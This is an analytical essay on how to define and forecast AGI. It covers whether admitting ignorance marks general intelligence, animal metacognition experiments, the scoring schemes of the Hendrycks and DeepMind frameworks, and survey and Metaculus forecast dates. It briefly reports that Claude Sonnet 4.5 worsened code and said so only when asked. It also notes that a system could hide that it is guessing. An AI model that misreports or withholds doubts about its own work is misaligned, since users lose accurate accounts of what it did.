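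A model with old training data has good reason to doubt a screenshot, which anyone can forge. Continuing to deny the event after seeing the news reports is a failure, and it counts against Sequoia by its own definition, since the models did not figure out what was going on. But Liu tested only one event, on models that their makers have since replaced, and people also sometimes refuse to believe the news.

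### Overconfident people

People are the one agreed example of general intelligence, so admitting ignorance cannot be necessary for it if many people fail to do so. This argument matters most to those who judge general intelligence by the standard of an individual person. The blog post *Well, That Happened Fast* quotes the *Nature* commentary by Chen and colleagues, which concludes that current models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans" do.

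Psychologists have long known that adults tend to be too sure of their answers, especially to difficult questions. Children tend to be even more overconfident. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* describes metacognition as developing late, mostly towards the end of the preschool years, and cites evidence that eight- and nine-year-olds predict their own performance better than six- and seven-year-olds.

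An even more striking comparison appears in Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review of the research. O'Madagain and colleagues let children and chimpanzees choose between two boxes with rewards of different sizes inside. They then turned the boxes to show a second view, through lenses that could make the smaller reward look larger. When the two views conflicted, chimpanzees and five-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before making their final choice. Three-year-olds did not. Yet a three-year-old can hold a conversation, and few people would call a chimpanzee the more generally intelligent of the two. (When the doubt came from a partner who pointed at the other box, the children of both ages checked and the chimpanzees took no notice.)

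Even young children with poor self-knowledge seem to have some sense of whether they are right. In another experiment in the review, children aged three to five did a memory test and then had to walk to another spot in time to collect any reward. They set off more often after right answers than after wrong ones, before anyone had told them how they had done. Chimpanzees did the same. The human evidence therefore refutes the claim that general intelligence requires accurate self-knowledge, but not the weaker claim that it requires at least a little. A generally intelligent person with no sense of being right or wrong would be a clear counterexample to the weaker claim, but these studies do not describe one.

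Experiments on monkeys come closest to separating ability from self-monitoring. Subias and colleagues report that when researchers temporarily switched off parts of the frontal cortex, monkeys became worse at judging their own memories but remembered just as well as before. A monkey can evidently do a memory task without monitoring itself properly. But the task was to match a picture, which takes seconds and involves no plan that could go wrong halfway, so the result doesn't show that the same monkey could manage a long task.

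### Monkeys and bees that decline hard tests

Sufficiency is easier to settle than necessity, because several animals decline hard tests at roughly the right moments. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* lists dolphins, rats and western scrub jays among those with some evidence of metacognition. The most thorough work is on rhesus macaques. In the usual design, the monkey sees a picture and later can either try to pick it out from several others or skip the test. Subias and colleagues report that macaques skip more often after a long delay, or when the experimenter has shown them no picture to remember.

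In a betting version, the monkey takes the test and then chooses between two symbols before learning the result. One brings a small, certain reward. The other brings a larger reward if the answer was right and a substantial loss if it was wrong. The monkeys generally chose the risky symbol after right answers and chose the certain reward more often after wrong ones.

Honeybees can do something similar. Macquarie University's *Honey bees demonstrate decision making process to avoid difficult choices* describes a two-chamber apparatus in which bees learned to find sweet nectar by following a rule about shapes. A wrong choice got them a bitter liquid, but they could leave without choosing. According to Discover Magazine, the target on hard trials was only slightly out of line with a reference shape. On impossible trials, both targets were exactly in line with it, so there was no right answer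 and the nectar was in effect placed at random.

Perry and Barron (2013), in *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, found that bees opted out more often when a trial was difficult, and that this improved their success rate. They also reported in a 2012 conference poster, *Honey bees avoiding decisions*, that some bees carried the habit over to a newly learned task.

Researchers disagree about what the animals are doing. A bee might simply learn that certain arrangements of shapes tend to lead to a bitter taste and fly away from them, without any sense of being unsure. Perry and Barron themselves leave this explanation open. An animal might also skip a test because no answer attracts it strongly enough. Others have suggested that it merely reacts to risk or anxiety. These explanations all depend on the distinction that the psychologist Josef Perner draws between being uncertain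 and knowing that one is uncertain.

For macaques, experimenters have done a good deal to rule out the simpler explanations:

- Some gave the rewards and penalties for a whole batch of trials at the end, so that the monkey could not connect a particular picture with a particular outcome.
- Others changed the task, and the monkeys went on skipping the hard trials.
- Offering the choice before the test, or a bet after it, means that skipping does not compete with an answer.
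- In one study, the researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to its brain. The monkey still skipped appropriately, although nothing on the screen could have told it to.

Subias and colleagues describe a consensus that simple learning cannot fully explain the primates' behaviour. They add that people, too, may use outside cues to judge how sure they are, so relying on such cues does not necessarily rule out metacognition.

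This dispute matters little for the ignorance criterion, because bees are not generally intelligent under either explanation. If they have only learned to avoid certain patterns, then declining at the right moments takes very little intelligence. If they do monitor their own uncertainty, then an insect brain is capable of metacognition. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* describes a simple form of metacognition that needs only a rule such as seeking more information when a memory does not come easily. An engineer could write that rule into a fairly simple program.

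### Narrow machines that abstain perfectly

Admitting ignorance is not sufficient for general intelligence. Chow's character reader of the 1950s rejected smudged letters, and nobody considered it generally intelligent. The dosage program with a time limit is a clearer counterexample, because it never gives a wrong answer and always abstains when it hasn't found an answer in time. Bastounis and colleagues use it to show that a trustworthy system is possible, but it can only compare two rates.

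Even a simple program can admit ignorance correctly on any subject. Kalai and colleagues imagine one that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums and otherwise prints "I don't know". A defender of the criterion might exclude bees and character readers, which abstain well in only one domain, by requiring an AGI to do so in all of them, but this program would still qualify. Excluding it means requiring that the system also know a great deal, or be able to work it out, and this second requirement would then identify an AGI almost by itself.

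### Ability and disposition

Tests of abstention measure what a system does when it is unsure, which depends on its incentives and habits as well as on what it can detect. In one experiment, for example, capuchin monkeys learned to sort patterns of dots and could press an "uncertain" key instead. They hardly ever pressed it, even when wrong answers brought penalties. According to Subias and colleagues, they pressed it more often on difficult trials after the experimenters changed the rewards, though still not very often. Capuchins also seem unusually willing to take risks, so their reluctance to press the key was probably at least partly a matter of temperament rather than an inability to tell when they were likely to be wrong.

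Language models behave in much the same way. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did so when a prompt offered them half a point for abstaining. If a system rarely abstains under one set of incentives, that is therefore poor evidence that it cannot detect its own ignorance. A tester should raise the reward for abstaining and check whether the system abstains more, and whether it does so on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

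Training can also damage the ability itself. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes experiments in which Yin and colleagues gave models requests for which no suitable software tool was available, so the right response was to decline. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, the models were more likely to call a tool that did not exist. Yin and colleagues traced this to changes in the internal activity that tracks whether a tool is reliable. If they are right, a better incentive at the time of the test would not fully restore the ability.

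Conversely, a system can claim ignorance it doesn't have. A chatbot may say that it cannot help with a topic its developer has forbidden, even when it knows the answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* classes this as a safety refusal and recommends scoring it separately from real uncertainty. The Turing test even rewards feigned ignorance, since a machine that instantly multiplied two twenty-digit numbers would reveal that it wasn't human.

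### The version that survives

Admitting ignorance is not sufficient for AGI, and saying "I don't know" is not necessary. A system could instead look up what it didn't know, ask for help, or give its best guess with an honest estimate of how likely it is to be right. Apes, for example, look for information they lack. They bend down to look inside tubes more often when they have not seen which one contains food. When experimenters made looking take more effort, the apes cut down on unnecessary looks but kept up the useful ones.

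A system that has to do long tasks without supervision must notice and act on a good share of its errors and gaps in its knowledge, unless its error rate is extremely low or something else catches the errors. This ability is therefore close to necessary under OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy, and under Bennett's definition, because an artificial scientist has to decide when to stop using what it knows and run another experiment. It is not necessary under the *Nature* commentary's definition, which accepts an oracle that only responds to questions.

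The ability to admit ignorance is more useful for ruling out AGI than for confirming it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of AGIs and 50% of capable systems that are not AGIs would pass a good test of this ability. Passing would then multiply the odds that a system is an AGI by 1.8, and failing would divide them by 5. A failure should count that much only if the system still cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones after the tester changes the incentives.

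## Definitions that make self-knowledge one ability among several

Definitions of AGI mentioned self-knowledge long before anyone designed a quiz to test it. Burnell and Kelly quote Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". These systems can also solve varied problems and learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created. Several later definitions also list self-knowledge among other abilities. How much a system loses by lacking it then depends on how the people who made the list measure self-knowledge and combine it with the other abilities.

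The grid by Morris and colleagues, which rates systems by performance and generality, is an early example. To count as general, a system has to handle metacognitive tasks as well as other non-physical ones. The paper's examples of metacognitive tasks are learning a new task and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help. The second comes close to the ignorance criterion, because a system has to notice that something is missing before it can ask. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes metacognitive skills more broadly as thinking about one's own thinking, including planning and self-evaluation. But the grid includes no test for these skills and requires competence at most cognitive tasks, not all, so it is unclear whether a system that never asked for help could qualify. According to Todd, the paper's 2025 update still places current systems at "Emerging AGI".

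### The well-educated adult

In an October 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI far more specifically, as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning the breadth and depth of that adult's abilities. They exclude physical skills. They also exclude economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

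"A Definition of AGI" uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which it calls the most empirically validated model of human cognition, to decide which abilities make up an adult's versatility. The theory rests on more than a century of factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many different tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The theory arranges these abilities in layers, with broad ones such as memory above narrow ones such as recalling a story. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

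Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and marked two OpenAI models.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in geometry | 4% | 10% |
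| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retell a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spot what is missing from a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
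| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain an equal weight of 10% because they did not want to guess which ones matter most in an AI, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. On-the-spot reasoning predicts how well people do on many other mental tasks, but they point out that this may not hold for machines.

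A perfect score is also a higher standard than the definition suggests. Its many requirements include competition-level algebra and scoring in the top tenth of people on abstract pattern puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test. Probably few well-educated adults would reach it, although all of them are generally intelligent.

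The project's website lists scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model that was more than a year old by late 2026. Updating the score takes some work because the definition is a list of tasks, not an automatic benchmark. It gives examples and some pass marks on existing tests, but people have to do much of the grading, and two graders could reach different totals.

### Four points for not hallucinating

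Hallucination is scored under long-term memory retrieval. Six of that domain's ten points are for fluency in tasks such as naming as many round objects as possible in a minute. The other four are for precision, which means not making things up. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for precision.

The sample questions cover two kinds of ignorance. Some have a false premise, such as a request to describe the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never happened. Others concern facts a model may well not have, such as Hendrycks's birthday. To earn the points, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, without tools. SimpleQA consists of factual questions that have answers, so the pass mark covers only the second kind.

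Because the test is pass or fail, it can hide substantial improvement. In experiments by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 made about a third as many errors on SimpleQA when it checked its answers for consistency, but it would score zero on this test either way. GPT-5 may therefore have been better than GPT-4 even though both have a zero in the precision column.

It is also unclear whether the pass mark's rate is a share of all questions or only of those the system did not get right. If Gemini 4 Carbon did as well on SimpleQA as on AA-Omniscience, it would pass on the first reading and fail on the second. A system that declined every question would pass on either reading. However, Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat results on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, so a sensible grader could still withhold the points.

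"A Definition of AGI" matches each of the six kinds of fluency to a narrow ability in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but names no counterpart for avoiding hallucination. The definition probably includes that ability more because of the known faults of chatbots than because of a century of testing people.

A few other points depend partly on recognising ignorance. To earn one of them, a system has to watch films up to three hours long and say when a film doesn't answer a question about it. One sample question is what Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count was according to Ben Kenobi in *Star Wars*, and the correct reply is that the film doesn't discuss it. A point for reading long documents has a similar condition. These items test whether the system notices a gap in the source rather than in its own knowledge. One memory task comes closer to testing self-knowledge, because the system must say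 if it has never seen a face before. None of these items scores how confident the system says it is.

### Metacognition as a faculty of its own

Self-knowledge is more prominent in the Google DeepMind framework of March 2026. Burnell and Kelly list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

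They divide metacognition into three parts:

- Metacognitive knowledge is what a system knows about itself, including its limitations, the contents of its memory, how it learns and how it tends to behave.
- Metacognitive monitoring is keeping track of its own thinking as it goes along. It includes estimating the chance that an answer is right, noticing errors, judging how well it has learned something, and remembering where a piece of information came from.
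- Metacognitive control is using that knowledge and monitoring to change course, for instance by correcting a mistake or by no longer studying what it already knows well.

Monitoring corresponds to the internal signal of ignorance and control to acting on it, but nothing corresponds to reporting it honestly. Burnell and Kelly call what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, its "propensities", and leave these for separate study. They list deception among the social skills, though they note that it could be a harmful capability. A system that knew it was guessing and hid this well could therefore have an excellent profile, so a good metacognition score would not guarantee that the system admits its ignorance to users.

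A programmer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to restructure some code, and the model made it more confusing. It said the change had not been a good idea only after the programmer asked whether it had been. The model may have had doubts all along that it could have reported, or it may have formed the opinion only because the question hinted at one.

Burnell and Kelly propose measuring the ten faculties in three stages. First, the system does a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Its developers have not seen the tasks, an independent party has checked them, and their formats vary because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten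 percentages.

The standard for metacognition is thus relative to people, whereas the 5% limit on hallucination is absolute. Adults tend to be overconfident, so the human standard for calibration may be rather easy to meet. A machine could be very overconfident and still be less so than most people in the sample.

Although there is no total score, Burnell and Kelly hold that a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If "lags behind" means falling below the median, most people would fail this standard too. Half of the sample is below the median on each faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. The true figure would be higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it could approach one half only if the same people were above the median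 on every faculty. A lower cutoff would be a fairer test of whether a system has the generality of an ordinary human.

The framework has not yet been used to judge any real system, since the profiles in the paper are all hypothetical. Burnell and Kelly list metacognition among several areas where the available tests have large gaps. To help fill them, Google DeepMind announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a data-science contest website. Burnell and Kelly invited the public to design tests of metacognition, learning, attention, executive functions and social cognition between 17 March and 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June.

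### What a component is worth

The same weakness can be trivial or fatal, depending on how the scores are combined. Let $x_i$ be a system's score on ability $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $w_i$ be that ability's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Three common rules are the weighted sum, the weighted geometric mean and the minimum:

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad G = \prod_i x_i^{\,w_i} \qquad M = \min_i x_i$$

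Suppose a system is tested on ten abilities, each weighted 10%. One is self-knowledge, and the system scores 90% on each of the other nine. The table shows the overall score as self-knowledge gets worse.

| Self-knowledge | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 86% | 85% | 50% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 10% |
| 1% | 81% | 57% | 1% |
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |

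Under the weighted sum, a system that lost self-knowledge altogether would lose 9 points, and perfect scores on the other nine abilities would exactly offset the loss. Under the minimum rule, no other score could offset it. A moderate weakness lowers the geometric mean fairly little, but a single score of zero makes the total zero, so the result depends heavily on how the tests are marked. For example, a system with a hallucination rate of 6% would get no points for precision under the pass mark of Hendrycks and colleagues, and if precision counted as a separate ability, the system's total would be zero.

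A weighted sum can also make an ability necessary for AGI, but only if the threshold is above $1-w$, where $w$ is the ability's weight. Avoiding hallucination has a weight of 4%, so it is necessary at any threshold above 96%, including the 100% that Hendrycks and colleagues require. At a threshold of 95%, a system that invented an answer whenever it lacked one could qualify as an AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part. This comparison fits the minimum rule, which judges a system by its lowest score, better than it fits their own method of adding up scores. They warn that a total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for every ability.

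The level at which scores are combined also matters. If we take the geometric mean of the ten domains in their table, GPT-5's score drops from 57% to zero, but only because it cannot store new memories. Its failure on hallucination does not reduce the score to zero, because points for fluency raise the retrieval domain to 4 out of 10. The DeepMind framework has a similar weakness. Burnell and Kelly list confidence calibration as one of ten abilities under metacognition, and the simplest method they mention for scoring a faculty is to pool the results of its tasks. With that method, a system could be badly calibrated and still do well on metacognition overall.

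The choice of rule should depend on whether one ability can stand in for another. Memory, planning and noticing one's own errors all have to work at once in a long unsupervised job, so a rule close to the minimum seems right. A sum may better describe the usefulness of a service that answers questions and has a person check the answers.

### Testing with or without tools

Hendrycks and colleagues switch off web search and other external tools for the hallucination test and the tests of memory storage. They want to exclude "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. For example, developers can put a whole history of earlier work into a model's prompt because the model cannot remember it. This is expensive, and it fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up, which hides its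 poor recall without fixing it.

One objection is that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do, regardless of how its parts divide the work. In the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a wolf-like creature called a Tine is about as clever as a wolf on its own, but four or five Tines can exchange thoughts by sound and together form one person. An examiner who tested the animals separately would conclude that the species was not very intelligent. Testing an AI system with its tools switched off may be the same mistake, if the language model is only one part of the mind being tested.

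It is also hard to say which workarounds count as contortions. A model that reasons in writing uses its skill with text to make up for weak logic, yet GPT-5 presumably reasoned this way on some of the questions, because it ran in a mode that automatically chooses when to reason at length. Expense cannot be the criterion, since training a language model is already hugely expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues allow search for questions about current affairs. They also suggest that long-term memory might take the form of an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. They would apparently count such a module as real memory but not count a database, though the distinction is rather subtle.

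The objection is strongest if the test is meant to identify every AGI. If a perfect score is sufficient for AGI but not necessary, a system that relies on tools might be an AGI and still fail. But then GPT-5's score of 57% does not show that it falls short of AGI, although Hendrycks and colleagues interpret it that way.

The best reply is that switching off tools is an experimental control. Psychologists don't let people search the internet during a memory test, because the test would no longer measure memory. Burnell and Kelly likewise argue that if a machine can look up historical events, a test of what it remembers about history becomes a test of how well it searches. A system that depends on public search engines may also have a practical weakness, since they can't supply what a user told it in private last week.

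This reply justifies testing a system without tools to find out why it fails, but not to decide whether it is an AGI. For an overall assessment, Burnell and Kelly prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and a model tested alone may behave quite differently from the product people use. They admit that, awkwardly, this makes a model more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They therefore insist that the people in the comparison get the same tools. Comparing whole systems with people who have the same tools seems the fairer way to decide whether something is an AGI.

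A test of self-knowledge could allow searches but deduct points for each one. Without a penalty, a system can look up everything without ever noticing what it doesn't know. If searching is impossible, the system can only abstain when it doesn't know, although looking up the answer would usually be better. Suppose there are 100 questions worth 1 point each, the system knows the answers to 60, and a search always finds the answer but loses 0.2 points. A system that searches only when it needs to scores 92, one that always searches scores 80, and one that never searches scores 60 at best, apart from lucky guesses.

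## How the choice of definition changes forecasts of AGI

The choice of definition can move a forecast of when AGI will arrive by decades. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, listed a median date of 23 August 2028 for the "first weakly general AI system" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The median is the date by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance.

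### The clauses behind a date

The easier question was originally about AGI itself. In its early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* required a single system to do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense.
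- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The site later changed the title. The version in Metaculus (2023) has the same opening criterion but calls the result "weakly general AI". The same achievement would therefore make a system an AGI under the old title but only a weakly general AI under the new one.

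None of the four criteria involves admitting ignorance. The system does have to be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. According to the question, this requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs and is not really meant to require "introspection".

Some of the clauses have become hard to apply. The Loebner Prize stopped after 2019, and no program ever won its silver medal, so someone would have to decide how long such a test lasts and who judges it. GPT-4.5 convinced judges in San Diego that it was human 73% of the time, but the question doesn't specify whether that counts as "reliably". Current models could surely do the mathematics in the SAT clause, but they have probably read far more than ten SAT exams, which could make them fail it. Outsiders could not check, because developers rarely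 publish what is in the training data.

A different problem with the Atari clause is that somebody has to run the test. Developers have little commercial reason to have a flagship model spend 100 hours on a game from 1984. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, one trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the "unified" clause. That market also required industry experts to agree that the system qualified, and another user refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Metaculus leaves disputes to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author.

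The median for this question has moved later. It stood at 18 October 2025 when the Manifold market opened. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed 19 April 2027, about 20 months away. By July 2026 it was about 25 months away. Models improved a great deal during that year, so the forecasters are unlikely to have lowered their opinion of AI. They may have come to doubt that anyone would ever demonstrate all four abilities in the required form. The median alone can't confirm this, but if it is true, the date now depends as much on whether forecasters expect a formal demonstration as on what they expect of the technology.

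### A stronger test with a model car

The other Metaculus question replaces the Loebner test with a two-hour conversation in which people can send text, images and audio. The conversation is "adversarial", meaning the judges are told to ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. The machine must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a large academic quiz, and solve 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies these criteria and includes a note that at least some humans must be able to meet each of them.

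80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers organisation, considers this definition both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so a system that could do any remote job might still be unable to build the car. But the criteria don't require long independent projects or new scientific insights, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In another small market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%. The market will resolve based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI.

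The two faults shift the date in opposite directions. AI should be able to do remote work before October 2032 if the car is the main obstacle, and after it if the missing long projects are harder than the car. Readers can't tell from the published median which part of the test the forecasters expect AI to pass last.

### Every task and every occupation

Even careful wording can produce inconsistent dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group of 1,714 forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answers were about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions excluded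 tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and concerned what is feasible rather than what companies adopt.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, or one complex task. If so, a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and the occupations would be automatable no later than the tasks. In general, if $A$ cannot happen without $B$, then at any date $t$

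$$P(B \text{ by } t) \;\geq\; P(A \text{ by } t)$$

so the 50% date for $B$ cannot be later than the one for $A$. Here $A$ is the automation of every task and $B$ the automation of every occupation, and the researchers' answers put $B$ 69 years later. The same reversal appears in every round of the survey.

| Survey | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
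| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row is the newest. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the series, collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% responded. After it removed those invited by mistake, 1,580 people remained in the analysis. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

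Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations first asked when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then asked people to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job will probably lead people to give a later date, while people asked about "every task" may think of tasks that computers already do.

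The surveys also show that wording affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Half of the researchers, chosen at random, named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the automation of every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. With random assignment and a sample of this size, differences in the researchers' beliefs about AI are very unlikely to explain the gap.

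Definitions also change as people retell the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but it describes the earlier milestone as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That phrase, from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, sets a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A reader of the review could reasonably conclude that the gap is not so odd, since most professions should be easier to automate than all of them.

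### A date that depends on a vote

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts along with "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked them about a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

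- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition answers most of the questions that others leave open, such as which humans count and how many tasks. But the panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed, not when one would exist. If the members kept disagreeing about what makes a task "economically useful", that date could slip even if the technology arrived on schedule.

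The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. People can easily omit that condition when they quote these years. A 50% chance by 2050, given that the event happens this century, is only about a 40% chance overall, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in about 2057. This conversion is rough because the published figures are medians from different people's answers, but removing the condition makes the experts' median year about seven years later.

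A footnote in the same publication defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition requires higher performance than the 90th percentile, but it might require it on fewer tasks than 90% of those in every occupation. It is unclear which definition each panel member had in mind.

The table puts the main forecasts in order of date.

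| What has to happen | Who made the forecast, and when | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| A system meets the four "weakly general" criteria | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| A system meets the stronger criteria, including the model car | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top-tenth professionals in every non-physical occupation | AI experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
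| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

Harder definitions don't always get later dates. The panel's definition excludes all physical work, yet its date is eight years later than the date for a definition that covers every task, including laundry and surgery. Some of the difference must come from who was asked, when they were asked and what form the question took.

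### Disagreement about words and about the world

Two forecasters can agree about the future and still give different dates for AGI. Suppose both expect AI to match the average office worker in 2030 and the best professional in every field in 2045. If one calls the first event AGI and the other calls the second event AGI, their AGI forecasts will differ by 15 years. An interviewer can check whether forecasters disagree about the definition or about the future by describing a particular future system in detail, including its abilities and failures. Asking each forecaster whether the system is an AGI will reveal differences in definition, while asking how likely it is to exist by 2035 will reveal differences in what they expect to happen.

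The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2034. It also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that point. Someone who defined AGI by the jobs it has taken over would therefore get a date roughly a decade later from the same beliefs. The limitations the post lists in current systems include hallucination, confusion, a lack of agency and poor awareness of their situation.

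Forecasts of AGI can differ even when the definition is the same. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters using the stronger Metaculus definition in 2022 gave a median estimate of a 25% chance by 2048. Metaculus users now give a 50% chance by 2032. Since the criteria are the same, the gap seems to reflect a real disagreement about when AGI will arrive, although the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out and many people have changed their minds since. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

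FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tries something similar with individual researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts. It compares them on one definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, and plots how each person's date has moved. This avoids the worst confusion, but the researchers' own definitions are similar, not identical, so some of the difference between their dates may still come from what they mean by AGI.

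The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, avoids the term AGI by defining a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The definition has no list of tasks to go out of date, and it measures usefulness by what a well-informed buyer would sacrifice. But no company ever has to make this choice, so an observer can only guess what the company would do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, which has "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its title. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, is a different event from both AGI and the Automated Coder. Treating 2027 and the expert panel's 2050 as two dates for AGI would therefore exaggerate the disagreement,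 though much of it is surely real.

People can interpret the same definition differently. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Judging whether a system already exists requires no forecast, and all the researchers could try the same products, so they must have disagreed about how well those products work or how wide a "wide range" is. The results don't show how much each contributed.

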